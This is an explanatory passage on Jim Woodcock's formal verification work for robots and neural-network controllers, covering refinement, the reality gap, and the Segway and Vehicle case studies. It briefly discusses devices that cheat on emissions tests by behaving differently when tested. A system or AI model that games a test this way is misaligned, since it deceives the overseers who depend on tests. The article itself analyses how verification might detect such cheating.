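# Jim Woodcock on what formal methods can and cannot guarantee for AI systems

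## Who Jim Woodcock is and what a formal guarantee says

Jim Woodcock (born 1956) is a British computer scientist who works on formal methods, which are techniques for describing software and machines in a language with an exact mathematical meaning and proving properties of those descriptions. He finished his doctorate at Liverpool in 1980. According to Kellogg College's *Prof Jim Woodcock*, he started in industry at GEC's Hirst Research Centre in Wembley, working on a distributed telephone exchange and software for the System X digital exchanges. In 1985 he joined Tony Hoare's Programming Research Group at Oxford, where IBM was paying for a mathematical description of CICS, its transaction processing system. The Oxford team won the 1992 Queen's Award for Technological Achievement for its work with IBM. Woodcock also worked on the security proofs for Mondex, NatWest Bank's smart card for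 electronic cash. According to the University of York's *Professor Jim Woodcock*, Mondex was the first commercial product to reach level E6 of ITSEC, a European scheme for grading security.

He moved to the University of Kent in 2001 and to York in 2004. At York he turned to machines with software inside them, and later to robots. He belongs to RoboStar, a York group for the software engineering of robots. The university made RoboStar a research centre in 2024, and FACS FACTS (2024), a newsletter for formal methods researchers, reported that it had branches in six countries. Woodcock retired from York that year and is now emeritus there. He also holds professorships at Aarhus University in Denmark and Southwest University in Chongqing.

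Woodcock's views on AI are scattered across a few talks and a larger number of joint papers. The talks under his name alone date from 2019. That January, he presented a research programme and six propositions at a Huawei symposium in Paris, in *Certifiable RAS Assurance using Integrated Formal Methods* (2019), where RAS stands for robots and autonomous systems. His May talk in Ningbo, *RoboStar* (2019), presented the group's methods. *RoboChart and RoboSim* (2019), a talk at the Verification Futures conference, covered checking a simulation against a design. He also spoke to the BCS, the British professional body for computing, in May 2024, but the slides for that talk, *Verifying System-Level Properties of Neural-Network Robotic Controllers* (2024), are by Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock.

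In *Formal Methods* (2009), the earliest joint paper relevant here, Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues surveyed industrial use. Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock weighed the field's strengths and weaknesses, with robots in mind, in *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018). Paoletti and Woodcock asked other researchers the question in the title of their paper *How to ensure safety of learning-enabled cyber-physical systems* (2023). Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock added neural networks to the group's modelling language in *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks* (2023), and Attala, Yan and colleagues extended that work in *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software* (2025).

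All of this concerns robots and control software. Neither the titles in Aarhus University's *Publications* list for him, which runs to 2026, nor the research interests on his York staff page mention large language models. He edited the journal *Formal Aspects of Computing* until June 2025. His successors, ter Beek and Johnsen (2026), noted in *Introducing the New Editors-in-Chief* that no member of the editorial board listed artificial intelligence as an expertise, and they invited papers on it.

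### The basic terms

Gleirscher and colleagues require a formal method to have a formal syntax, which fixes what counts as a well-formed description, and a formal semantics, which maps each description to a mathematical structure. Requirements in plain English have neither. They class UML, the diagram notation that many software engineers use, as semi-formal. The semantics makes proof possible. Without it, two engineers can look at the same arrow between two boxes in a diagram and disagree about whether the robot may still be turning when it reaches the second box, and until they settle that, they have no definite claim to prove.

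A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. Proofs are about models, which are mathematical descriptions of the software, the machine or its surroundings.

Refinement connects the two. One simple version treats a behaviour as a trace, meaning a finite sequence of events such as ⟨obstacle, stop, clear, move⟩. A specification P then amounts to a set of permitted traces, a model M has a set of possible ones, and M refines P when

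traces(M) ⊆ traces(P),

that is, when the specification allows everything the model can do. The relation chains. If a detailed design refines an outline, and the outline refines the specification, then the detailed design refines the specification too, so engineers can work towards code in small steps and check each one.

The two main ways to establish such a relation are model checking and theorem proving. Model checking automatically searches all the states of a model for a violation. Theorem proving derives the property by logical steps that a computer checks, usually with a person guiding the derivation. In the Ningbo talk, Woodcock assigned model checking to models with a bounded number of states and theorem proving to unbounded or infinite ones. This division is practical because a search has to finish and the number of states grows quickly. Thirty on/off variables already give more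 than a billion combinations. In his slides, Woodcock warned of a "large state-space for simple state-machines", though he also reported that compressing the state space was highly effective.

When a model checker finds a violation, it returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks the property. One of Woodcock's examples in Ningbo was a robot that searches for chemical spills, avoids obstacles and drops a flag when it finds a spill. Model checking proved that every gas reading leads to a command to resume, stop or turn, and that the robot does not terminate if there is no gas. It found a violation of the requirement that the robot react to each movement command before the software issues another. An engineer can replay the counterexample and decide whether to change the design or the requirement.

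### RoboChart and the tools behind it

RoboChart is the diagram language that Woodcock and his York colleagues developed for robot control software. An engineer draws state machines, much as in UML, and can add time limits and probabilistic choices. The top-level unit, a module, contains one or more controllers and a "robotic platform". The platform represents the physical robot only as a list of what the software can sense and command, such as an event for an obstacle and an operation for moving. Friction, battery wear and the weather are absent unless somebody models them separately.

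Three tools underlie the RoboChart diagrams. CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes) is Hoare's notation for systems whose parts run side by side and exchange events, and it gives the diagrams their mathematical meaning. Unifying Theories of Programming is a framework by Hoare and He Jifeng for defining the meanings of different languages in one logical setting, so that results about timing and concurrency, for instance, can be combined. Isabelle is a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic.

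RoboTool, the software in which engineers draw RoboChart models, does the translation. According to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), the user writes properties in a controlled form of English, and RoboTool generates the mathematical versions, runs the model checkers and produces a report. The checkers include FDR, which works on CSP, and PRISM, which handles probabilities. The user never needs to see the mathematics, and the University of York describes hiding it from practitioners as part of the RoboStar approach. This makes the method far easier to adopt, but someone who reads "verified" in the report may not know what went into the model.

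### The conditional form

Every guarantee from these tools has the same form:

*If the assumptions about the surroundings hold, and the model matches the system, then the system meets the specification.*

Only part of that sentence is a theorem. Write S for the real robot and A for the assumptions. The computer checks that, in any surroundings that satisfy A,

traces(M) ⊆ traces(P).

To conclude anything about the robot, one also needs

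traces(S) ⊆ traces(M),

which means that the real machine never does anything the model leaves out. The two together give traces(S) ⊆ traces(P), the conclusion everyone wants. But S is made of metal and wire, and no prover can take it as input. Gleirscher and colleagues hold that nobody can model the behaviour of a physical entity precisely, and they count this "reality gap" among the known weaknesses of the approach.

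The second condition requires only that the model permit every behaviour the real system can show, so the model can be inexact. Suppose a robot takes either 0.2 or 0.4 seconds to brake, and nobody knows which. A model that permits any braking time up to 0.5 seconds covers both cases, so a safety proof about that model also applies to the robot. But a looser model supports fewer proofs, because the property must also hold for behaviours that the robot will never show.

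So a robot with a correct proof can still be unsafe if the specification is wrong, an assumption is false, or the model does not match the system. Woodcock's diagrams include the assumptions alongside the proofs. In Ningbo he showed a development process that ends with code, proofs, test results, assumptions and environment restrictions, under a stamp reading "certified for safe use". The diagram in the joint 2024 slides has the same contents and the stamp "guaranteed trustworthiness". Both stamps make stronger claims than the lists beside them support, and a buyer would do better to read the lists. Woodcock wrote on an early Ningbo slide that full verification "is beyond the state of the art".

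### A controller with two states

A small invented example shows how much the theorem guarantees. A robot's controller has two states, Stopped and Moving, and starts in Stopped. Once per cycle, it reads an obstacle signal, which is either on or off, and chooses its next state. The required property is that the robot never moves while the obstacle signal is on.

| State before | Signal | State after |
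|---|---|---|
| Stopped | on | Stopped |
| Stopped | off | Moving |
| Moving | on | Stopped |
| Moving | off | Moving |

The table is the whole model, so an exhaustive check only has to examine its four rows. It finds none in which the signal is on and the controller ends in Moving. Every run is a chain of these steps, so the property holds for runs of any length. Testing individual runs cannot establish this. In twenty cycles the signal can follow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different histories, and a thousand test runs of that length cover at most a thousand of them.

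For this controller the difference hardly matters, because any sensible test would expose a wrong row. But suppose the robot keeps halting for a signal that seems to be stuck, so a programmer adds a time-out. After twenty consecutive cycles with the signal on, the controller now moves anyway and resets its count. The model now has 21 states, because it must remember the count, and 42 possible steps. Of the million or so possible twenty-cycle histories, only the one with the signal on throughout triggers the fault. A tester who picks a thousand histories by fair coin flips has just under a one in a thousand chance of including it. A model checker goes through the 42 steps, reaches the bad one and prints the history that leads to it.

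This comparison slightly overstates the model checker's advantage. A tester who suspected a time-out could quickly write the failing run by hand. Some testing tools also use a program's branch conditions to work out which inputs would drive it down each path; Gleirscher and colleagues mention that Samsung used this technique on its flash storage software. The exhaustive check has the advantage that nobody needs to suspect a problem first.

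Real systems contain similar controllers. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) presents a RoboChart model of a ground vehicle that inspects nuclear sites for radiation. A safety layer sits between the part that issues movement commands and the part that carries them out. It compares each command with the current hazard level and either forwards or suppresses the command.

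If the sensor on the original controller, the one without the time-out, breaks so that the signal stays off, and a crate is in the way, the controller reads "off", selects Moving and drives into the crate. The proof is still correct, and the property holds throughout, because the signal is never on. The assumption that failed, that the signal comes on whenever there is an obstacle ahead, appears nowhere in the table. Running the check again, or on a faster computer, would not have helped.

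The specification is also incomplete. A controller that never leaves Stopped satisfies "never move while the obstacle signal is on", but it is useless. Someone has to think to add the requirement that the robot must move when the way is clear. CSP can express this kind of requirement because it has versions of refinement that track which events a system may refuse as well as which it performs, but no tool will detect that the requirement is missing.

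The model treats stopping as instantaneous. In the table, "Stopped" means the software has commanded a stop, but a loaded robot on a wet floor keeps rolling for some distance after receiving the command. The controller also reads the signal only once per cycle, so it does not detect an obstacle that appears just after one reading until the next. Whether either delay matters depends on the robot's speed, brakes and sensor range, none of which the model includes.

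## Checking the specification and the model of the world

A proof cannot correct the specification, because it takes the specification as given. It is hard to establish how often bad specifications cause accidents. Gleirscher and colleagues cite a figure that specification errors make up 44% of the causes of safety-critical software incidents. They took it from *Out of control* (2003), a booklet by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, which covered 34 incidents. The counts below follow from the percentages in FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a notice for facilities managers (FMs).

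| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

The incidents also all happened more than thirty years ago, since HSE kept the analysis unchanged from the 1995 edition, though it maintained that the lessons still applied. Bowell, Cleland and Emmet (2002), in *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, describe them as incidents involving control systems, which need not contain any software. Bowell worked at HSE, which by then wanted a successor with more cases. Even if HSE had drawn the 34 incidents at random, which seems unlikely for a booklet of cautionary cases, 15 out of 34 would be consistent with a true share anywhere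 from about 29% to 61%. The figure is good evidence that bad specifications cause accidents, but weak evidence of how many they cause.

Gleirscher and colleagues also draw on a larger and newer sample of 377 incident reports from open databases in aviation, road transport, rail, energy and other sectors. Human error and specification error appeared as root causes in these reports more often than faults in the software's implementation. The analysis comes from a 2016 master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2018) summarises the same work, which included seven interviews with safety practitioners.

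That seems to support the HSE figure, but the reports are too poor to confirm it. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, the investigations were often too shallow or their details were inaccessible, and the reports rarely recorded causes in a way that revealed anything about the technology or how engineers had developed it. Reports on cars contained relatively few technology-related errors, but they were also among the least informative, so the low count may only mean that nobody examined the software. One interviewee thought that far more software-related incidents were hidden than known. The researchers shared that intuition but had no clear evidence for it, and the missing cases could raise or lower the share of specification errors.

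Their account of Toyota's unintended acceleration shows that the causes an inquiry finds can depend on how deeply it looks. The first investigation blamed floor mats and sticky pedals. NASA experts then tested the control system and ran automated analysis on it, but reached no conclusion. A third investigation reviewed the code and found defects in the software and the safety architecture that were likely causes. A database entry based on the first investigation would list a problem with floor mats and omit these defects.

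Gleirscher and colleagues also criticise the main safety standards: IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general, ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software. To them, the binding parts on writing requirements, validating them and analysing hazards seem below the state of the art. Even at the highest risk levels, these standards "highly recommend" formal methods without requiring them. The researchers favour a proposal by the software engineer John Knight to replace evidence about the process with evidence about the product. For example, a search that finds no contradictory requirements is evidence about the requirements themselves, while a signed record of a requirements review only shows that a meeting took place.

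Researchers in formal methods stand to gain from this argument, but the practitioners who answered Gleirscher and Nyokabi's online survey also considered current standards and methods largely inadequate for technologies such as machine learning. The survey had 124 volunteer respondents, and its designers warned against drawing confident general conclusions. In any case, making formal methods compulsory would help more with conflicting requirements than with missing ones.

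### Which layer a proof reaches

Even with the right specification, a proof may cover only a small part of what matters. Gleirscher and colleagues divide a robotic system into four nested layers: the software, the controller that contains it, the machine, and the machine together with its surroundings, which they call the plant or process. A proof about the software covers only the innermost layer, and someone has to justify a further assumption at each step outwards.

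| Layer | In a delivery robot | What a software proof assumes about it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The program that chooses between "move" and "stop" | The code matches the model |
| Controller | Processor, memory and clock | Instructions run as described, and on time |
| Machine | Wheels, brakes and sensors | The brakes and sensors work as well as expected |
| Process | The robot among floors, crates and people | Floors have enough grip, and obstacles behave as expected |

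"The program never selects Moving while the obstacle signal is on" is a statement about the software. It implies the statement about the process, "The robot never hits anyone", only if all the assumptions in the right-hand column hold.

The assumption about the controller can be wrong, though it may look the safest because chip designers have used model checking for decades. Gleirscher and colleagues give the example of Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that became public in 2018. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work still changes which data are in the processor's fast memory. Another program can detect the change by timing its own reads, and so work out data it has no permission to see. Someone could correctly prove that an operating system keeps two programs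 apart and still miss this leak, because the model of the processor leaves out timing.

Gleirscher and colleagues add that timing specifications for these optimised operations are unavailable, so people who verify software have nothing to check their assumptions against. Timing matters for a robot even where there are no secrets to steal, because a stop command that arrives late may be useless.

### The reality gap

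Layers further out are harder to model. No model of a physical thing is exact, and adding detail to make it more accurate also makes it harder to analyse. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore judge a model by how informative it is about the problem at hand, rather than by how correct or detailed it is. A model that leaves out the floor, for example, may be good enough for checking the order of commands but useless for predicting collisions.

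Roboticists were using the term "reality gap" for simulations in the 1990s, before Gleirscher and colleagues applied it to formal proof. Both provers and simulators work on a simplified world, though a prover covers every run and a simulator computes only some.

The philosopher James Fetzer went further. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, he doubted that verifying a model of a program could yield any knowledge about the dependability of the implementation. He is right if no measurements give good reason to think that the machine stays within the model. When such measurements exist, his doubt goes too far, because the proof extends that evidence to combinations of events that nobody has tried.

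Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A robot travels at 2 m/s and senses obstacles 1.5 m ahead. Its designers assume that it brakes at 2 m/s², meaning that it loses 2 m/s of speed every second. The stopping distance from speed v at braking rate a is v²/2a, if the brakes act at once:

- on a dry floor, 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 m;
- on a wet floor, where braking falls to 1 m/s², 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m.

The robot stops with half a metre to spare on the dry floor, and an engineer can prove that it never hits a stationary obstacle. It hits the obstacle at 1 m/s on the wet floor. The proof contains no error, but it assumes that the robot brakes at 2 m/s² or more, and the robot braked less sharply than that on the wet floor.

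The engineer could assume braking of only 1 m/s² and prove the property again, so that the proof covers both floors. The robot would then need a speed limit of √(2 × 1 × 1.5), or about 1.7 m/s, roughly 13% lower than before. Someone would still have to measure the braking with a full load and worn tyres, on the floor where the robot will work.

The word "stationary" adds another assumption, that obstacles don't move. Suppose a person starts 1.5 m from the robot and walks towards it at 1 m/s on the dry floor without stopping. In the one second the robot needs to halt, it and the person each cover 1 m, so they collide. Successful trials with crates would not have revealed this, however many were run.

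### RoboWorld and models of the surroundings

The York group responds by modelling the surroundings too, so that assumptions of this kind are written down. In Ningbo in 2019, Woodcock listed physical models of robots and models of the environment as current work. By 2024, Attala and colleagues could show a set of linked models, including RoboWorld, a notation for the assumptions and operational requirements under which a robot is meant to work.

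One of their slides shows the models that connect an obstacle to the robot's control software. The software receives an event, "obstacle left". A platform mapping defines how a sensor voltage becomes that event. The physical model describes the robot's links, joints, sensors and actuators, and includes an equation for the sensor, which responds to infrared light. An environment mapping describes how an object's properties, such as its colour, affect that light, and a scenario model gives the positions of the objects and the robot. Commands go from the software to the surroundings. The software's "move" becomes a desired speed, then a torque at the motors, then a force on the surroundings.

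The stack is a clear improvement on the two-state controller, whose table had no place for the assumption that the signal comes on whenever there is an obstacle ahead. The stack splits that assumption into smaller ones that people can test separately. If a dark crate reflects too little infrared light, they can record that in the environment mapping. The table below applies the stack to the braking robot.

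| Model | What it makes explicit | What someone must still check |
|---|---|---|
| RoboWorld | Where the robot may work, for instance only on dry floors | Whether the site is like that, and stays like that |
| Platform mapping | Which voltage counts as an obstacle | Whether the threshold suits the sensors actually fitted |
| Physical model | How the sensors, motors and brakes respond | Their measured performance, including wear |
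| Environment mapping | How an object's colour affects the reflected light | What objects are on the site |
| Scenario model | Where the objects and the robot are | Whether the chosen scenarios cover the ones that occur |

Assuming that floors are dry also creates work for the operator, who must keep the robot off wet floors or fit a sensor that detects them. Relying on that sensor will require further assumptions.

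Some uncertainties are easier to express as probabilistic choices in RoboChart. In Ningbo, Woodcock distinguished the qualitative results that come from CSP from the quantitative ones that come from PRISM and a similar tool, Storm. For example, an engineer can use CSP to check whether a collision is possible, and PRISM or Storm to calculate how likely it is, given the probabilities that the engineer put in.

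Those inputs need care. Suppose the braking robot meets 100 obstacles a day, and on average the floor is wet for 1% of them. If the wet encounters occur independently, the chance of at least one collision on a given day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If instead the cleaners soak the whole hall on one day in a hundred, the chance is 1%, but on that day the robot will hit every obstacle it meets. PRISM could analyse either model correctly, but because both contain the same 1%, someone has to find out from the cleaners which one describes the hall.

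The stack was still incomplete in 2024. Attala and colleagues listed human behaviour as ongoing work, and the collision with the walking person can't be modelled without it. In their work on neural networks, they left probabilistic models for later.

### Reliability and beneficiality

A robot could satisfy all these models and still do something nobody wants. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023), which Woodcock co-wrote, separates reliability from "beneficiality", a term it credits to Chatila and colleagues. A system is reliable if it consistently works as intended. Beneficiality concerns whether the system's decisions are for people's benefit, so it covers why the system acts as well as what it does. The paper's examples are the robot in *The Terminator*, which one would prefer to be unreliable, and real systems that covertly pollute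 more than the law allows.

Mousavi and colleagues argue that verification can help to establish that a system is beneficial as well as reliable. They report verifying rules for autonomous systems, and they cite a study that checks an autonomous vehicle against the regulations for road junctions. Such verification works where somebody has already turned the benefit into a rule.

Cheating on an emissions test is harder to specify than the legal limit on pollution, which is a number. A device that cheats stays within the limit during the official test, so an investigator has to compare runs, for instance by requiring emissions on the road to stay close to those in the test whenever the driving is similar. Trace refinement can't express this requirement, because it checks each run separately against a set of permitted runs. Properties that relate several runs can express it, and the study that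 Mousavi and colleagues cite for the pollution case uses them.

The pollution case also raises the question of whose benefit counts. Mousavi and colleagues define trust by whether a system helps achieve the user's goal. But a driver might be happy with a car whose exhaust harms the people who breathe it. Someone has to decide how to weigh the driver's goal against that harm before there is a property to prove.

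One of the consortium's case studies is a robot arm that helps people to dress. An engineer could specify a maximum force on the sleeve and require the arm to stop when the person asks. But a person with a weak shoulder might be better off struggling with the sleeve alone, to keep the joint moving, and whether this is so could change from day to day. The engineer could write a rule for this too and prove that the robot reliably follows it, but the person, and perhaps a physiotherapist, would have to judge whether the rule is good for that person.

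Engineers can examine the reasons for a system's choices more easily in some designs than in others. Mousavi and colleagues are developing ways to verify decision-making by software agents. If an agent has explicit goals and beliefs, an engineer can try to prove that it never chooses an action that it predicts will hurt someone. The prediction can still be wrong, which is another example of the reality gap. A neural network usually has no written goals to inspect. For a network that recognises people in camera images, nobody can write a complete specification of which images contain a person.

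## Proving properties of a robot controlled by a neural network

A network that balances or steers a robot is easier to specify than one that recognises people, because engineers often already have an ordinary program for the same job. Attala and colleagues use such programs as specifications. For this purpose, a neural network is a function from input numbers to output numbers, and its behaviour depends on weights that training has adjusted to fit data.

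In the 2024 talk, Attala and colleagues explained that existing tools prove facts about a network alone, such as the range of its outputs, while a robot's safety depends on all of its control software. One of their examples is a network that sets a motor's voltage from the slope of the floor. It takes a sensor voltage between 0 and 1 V, multiplies it by 5 and adds 1, so a solver can easily prove that the output stays between 1 and 6 V. But the motor starts to move at 1 V, so this network can never hold the robot still. If the robot must stop for an obstacle, some other part of the software has to cut the network off, and proving that it does requires analysing more than the network.

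The slides also give reasons for using neural networks despite this difficulty. Networks can learn complicated relationships that engineers can't easily write down, handle large amounts of sensor data, and adapt to situations that the training data did not cover. But they need a lot of training data, may be unstable, are hard to interpret, and raise concerns about correctness and safety. Many robots therefore combine neural networks with conventional programs, which usually handle task planning and safety-critical operations.

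*Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (Attala, 2023), a doctoral thesis that Cavalcanti and Woodcock supervised, gives a more modest reason. In an aircraft collision avoidance system, a network replaced a large look-up table. The network was about as accurate, ran faster and needed a thousandth of the storage. This kind of benefit suits the York method best because the method needs an existing controller to compare the network with.

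### From a controller to a network

The York team's example is a Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to keep correcting its tilt to stay upright. One component of its software computes

output = P × error + D × difference,

where the error is the measured tilt, the difference is a gyroscope reading, and P and D are constants that an engineer chooses. Attala and colleagues replaced this component with a network that has the same inputs and output, and left the rest of the software alone. The formula became the network's specification.

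This gives a right answer for every possible pair of inputs, which few specifications of networks do. But the network also inherits the formula's faults. If P is too small for the formula to keep the Segway upright, a network that copies it perfectly will let the Segway fall too. The network also can't adapt to new situations in ways the formula doesn't, since any large departure from the formula counts as an error.

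To fit the network into RoboChart, the team modelled each neuron as a CSP process. A neuron receives a number from each neuron in the layer before, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results together with a constant called the bias. It then applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In the 2023 paper's example, both inputs are 1, both weights are 0.5 and the bias is 0.75, so the neuron computes

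max(0, 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 + 0.75) = 1.75.

The neuron sends 1.75 to the next layer as an event, much as another component might send "stop". If its bias were −1.25, the sum would be −0.25 and it would send 0.

The neurons in a layer work in parallel, and the model hides the messages between layers, so the rest of the software interacts only with the network's inputs and outputs. The hidden messages can occur in many orders, but the team argued that the order never affects the output. This allowed them to reason about a simpler version that computes one neuron at a time. Attala supported this argument by checking networks of various sizes with the model checker FDR.

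FDR can also compare the network with the original controller, but only after the real numbers are replaced with a few discrete values. With those values, the network and the controller refined each other. Real-valued inputs needed a different method.

### Conformance

Ordinary refinement is too strict for a trained network, which will almost never reproduce the formula exactly. Attala and colleagues therefore defined conformance, which tolerates small errors in the outputs. In terms of traces, a network N conforms to a controller C with tolerance ε if

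traces(N) ⊆ traces(C_ε),

where C_ε is the same as C except that each output value may be off by up to ε. The inputs and the order of events must still match exactly, and the full definition also covers which events the network must be ready to accept.

If, for illustration, P = 0.9 and D = 0.1, the formula gives 0.38 for an error of 0.4 and a difference of 0.2. With ε = 0.085, a network may output 0.42 but not 0.48.

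The team then proved that conformance holds if |N(x) − F(x)| ≤ ε for every allowed input x, where F is the formula. They checked this condition with Marabou, a solver for neural networks from Stanford University and the company Galois. ReLU makes such checks manageable because each neuron either passes on its sum or outputs zero. Once the solver has fixed which happens at every neuron, the network is just a weighted sum. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ such cases, though a good solver can rule out many at once. If the condition fails, Marabou returns a counterexample, which engineers can use to retrain the network.

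Before calling Marabou, the team divided each input's range into intervals. With two inputs, this cuts the square of possible inputs into small boxes. Within each box, Marabou compares the network's output with limits set by the formula's values at the box's corners, and the result depends on which corner sets which limit.

Suppose both inputs lie between 0.50 and 0.51. With the constants above, the formula gives 0.50 at the lower corner and 0.51 at the upper one.

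| Condition | Output must lie between | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Attala and colleagues, 2023 | 0.50 − 0.085 = 0.415 and 0.51 + 0.085 = 0.595 | 0.095 |
| Attala and colleagues, 2025 | 0.51 − 0.085 = 0.425 and 0.50 + 0.085 = 0.585 | 0.085 |

The same holds for any target that increases with its inputs. Write F_low and F_high for its values at the two corners, so that F_low ≤ F(x) ≤ F_high everywhere in the box. The 2025 condition requires

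F_high − ε − δ < N(x) < F_low + ε + δ,

which implies |N(x) − F(x)| < ε + δ. (The tiny number δ is there because Marabou can't handle strict inequalities.) The condition printed in 2023 has the corners the other way round, so it only limits the error to ε + (F_high − F_low). Attala's proof treats the step from the exact comparison to the corners as an equivalence, but the corner condition is weaker. With boxes 0.01 wide this hardly matters. With boxes 0.1 wide, it would let through errors of almost 0.185 under a stated tolerance of 0.085.

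Conversely, the 2025 condition can reject good networks. If both inputs range from 0.5 to 0.6, it requires every output over that range to exceed 0.6 − 0.085 = 0.515. A perfect copy of the formula fails because it gives 0.50 when both inputs are 0.5. A smaller tolerance therefore requires narrower intervals.

Narrow intervals soon require a lot of computation. Each box combines one interval from every input, so k intervals on each of n inputs make kⁿ boxes. A hundred intervals per input make 10,000 boxes for two inputs and ten billion for five. For a camera image of 10,000 pixels, even two intervals per pixel would make 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ boxes.

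### The Segway result

In 2025, Attala and colleagues applied the method to a network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output. They scaled the inputs to between 0 and 1, divided each range into 100 intervals and set δ to 0.000001. They obtained ε = 0.085, so the network's output never differs from the formula's by more than about 8.5% of the scaled range. The actual maximum difference may be smaller, because Marabou checks a given tolerance and does not search for the smallest one that works.

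This is a tiny network. Attala prints the trained weights of one with the same shape, and for inputs between 0 and 1 they multiply out to roughly

0.915 × error + 0.099 × difference − 0.014,

with any negative result replaced by zero. This is almost the same kind of formula as the one the network replaced, and a patient person could check it by hand. The case is a reasonable test of whether the tools fit together, but it says little about how the method would cope with a network that anyone needs.

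The team used the theorem prover Isabelle to extend the result to the whole software. They had already proved that if P is not zero, the other constants (including D) are zero, and the tilt reading lies between −maxAngle and maxAngle, then the original software sets both motor speeds to the tilt multiplied by P. Given conformance, the same property holds for the version with the network, except that the speeds may be off by a small tolerance. Because D is zero, the property describes a simplified Segway that reacts only to its tilt. The tolerance must also come from a check that uses the same constants, since a network can be close to one formula and far from another.

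The error doesn't grow as it passes through the rest of this software. The software adds the network's output to the results of two other components to set each motor's speed, so an error of ε changes each speed by at most ε. It also stops the motors if the tilt exceeds maxAngle, but this check uses the sensor reading, which the network can't affect.

In other software, the network's error could have a larger effect. If the software multiplied the network's output by ten, the error would grow tenfold. If it compared the output with a threshold, a tiny error could change "stop" to "go". Attala and colleagues leave for future work the general question of how errors spread. Tolerances can also add up because, as Attala points out, conformance is not transitive. If one component is within 0.085 of a second, and the second is within 0.085 of a third, the first and third may be up to 0.17 apart.

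The theorem covers sensor readings and motor commands but does not mention the machine's weight, its wheels or the ground, so the proof does not appear to establish that the Segway stays upright. A fixed tolerance could matter most when the Segway is nearly balanced. Suppose that 0.5 on the scaled output means no push. The formula might give 0.52, a gentle push forwards, while a network within the tolerance outputs 0.44, a push backwards. The next correction might well put this right, but proving that would require a model of the machine.

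### Which networks and controllers qualify

The method applies to trained networks whose weights stay fixed. If a robot keeps learning after deployment, the proof no longer applies to its updated network. The network must also use ReLU and be fully connected, meaning that each neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. The team expects other activation functions and convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, to need only small changes to the method. Recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, would need larger changes.

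The controller must also work in cycles, taking all its inputs before it produces any output and storing nothing between cycles. This rules out the PID controllers that many machines use, because they add a third term for the sum of past errors, and a component without memory can't keep a running sum. Attala and colleagues note that the Segway component lacks this term, although it is called AnglePID. An engineer could work around the restriction by adding another component to keep the sum and pass it to the network as a third input.

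Some steps in the 2025 toolchain were still manual. RoboTool could translate a diagram into a notation that Isabelle accepts, but the automatic translation from that notation into the logic used for the proofs was unfinished. A mistake in the manual translation could lead to a valid proof about the wrong model. The proofs also use exact real numbers, while Attala expects networks to run on 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. For a network with two neurons, the rounding error is negligible compared with 0.085, but a much larger network would need a separate check.

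### Proofs that include the physical world

Other researchers do include the physical world in their proofs. According to Attala and colleagues, the dominant approach puts the software, the robot and its surroundings into a single model called a hybrid automaton, which combines discrete states with continuous motion. Tools can then calculate which states the whole system can reach. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues object in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) that such tools usually cover only a limited period, rarely more than a few hundred time steps.

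Their alternative uses Vehicle, a language that Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, designed for specifying networks. An engineer writes the specification once, and Vehicle translates it for the training software, for Marabou and for a theorem prover. In their example, a car has to stay on a road 6 m wide in a changing crosswind. Its sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25 m, and the wind can shift by up to 1 unit per time step. The network reads the current and previous sensor values and changes the car's sideways velocity. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 m of the centre, it must satisfy

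|output + 2 × current − previous| < 1.25.

In the model, the car's next position is the expression inside the bars plus the effects of sensor error and wind. The current sensor error counts twice and the previous one once, so together they add at most 0.75 m, and the wind adds at most 1 m. The total stays below 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 m, so the car is still on the road. Its next reading is then also within 3.25 m, so the argument repeats for as long as the car drives.

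The condition on the network is effectively conformance, although it isn't called that. It requires the output to be within 1.25 of the target "previous − 2 × current" at every point in the range, without dividing the range into boxes. The Segway formula is also a weighted sum, so the York team could probably have done the same. Boxes would still be useful for a target that increases along a curve.

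Daggitt and colleagues proved the car's safety in four theorem provers, including Isabelle. They then verified a device that doses patients with the antibiotic vancomycin, showing that the modelled drug concentration never exceeds a safe limit. The device's neural network has five inputs and hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, giving it almost 9,000 weights, compared with three for the Segway.

But the dosing specification only requires that doses are never negative and never push the concentration over the limit. A network that always gave a dose of zero would pass, like the controller that never leaves Stopped. The York method excludes such a network by requiring it to do roughly what a working controller does. Vehicle, however, gives the network more freedom to improve on existing controllers.

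Both methods also depend on Marabou's answers being correct. In the Vehicle proofs, the theorem prover takes those answers as assumptions. Marabou can produce certificates for its answers, and both groups see checking these certificates in a theorem prover as a way to remove this dependence.

### Network size and the problem of perception

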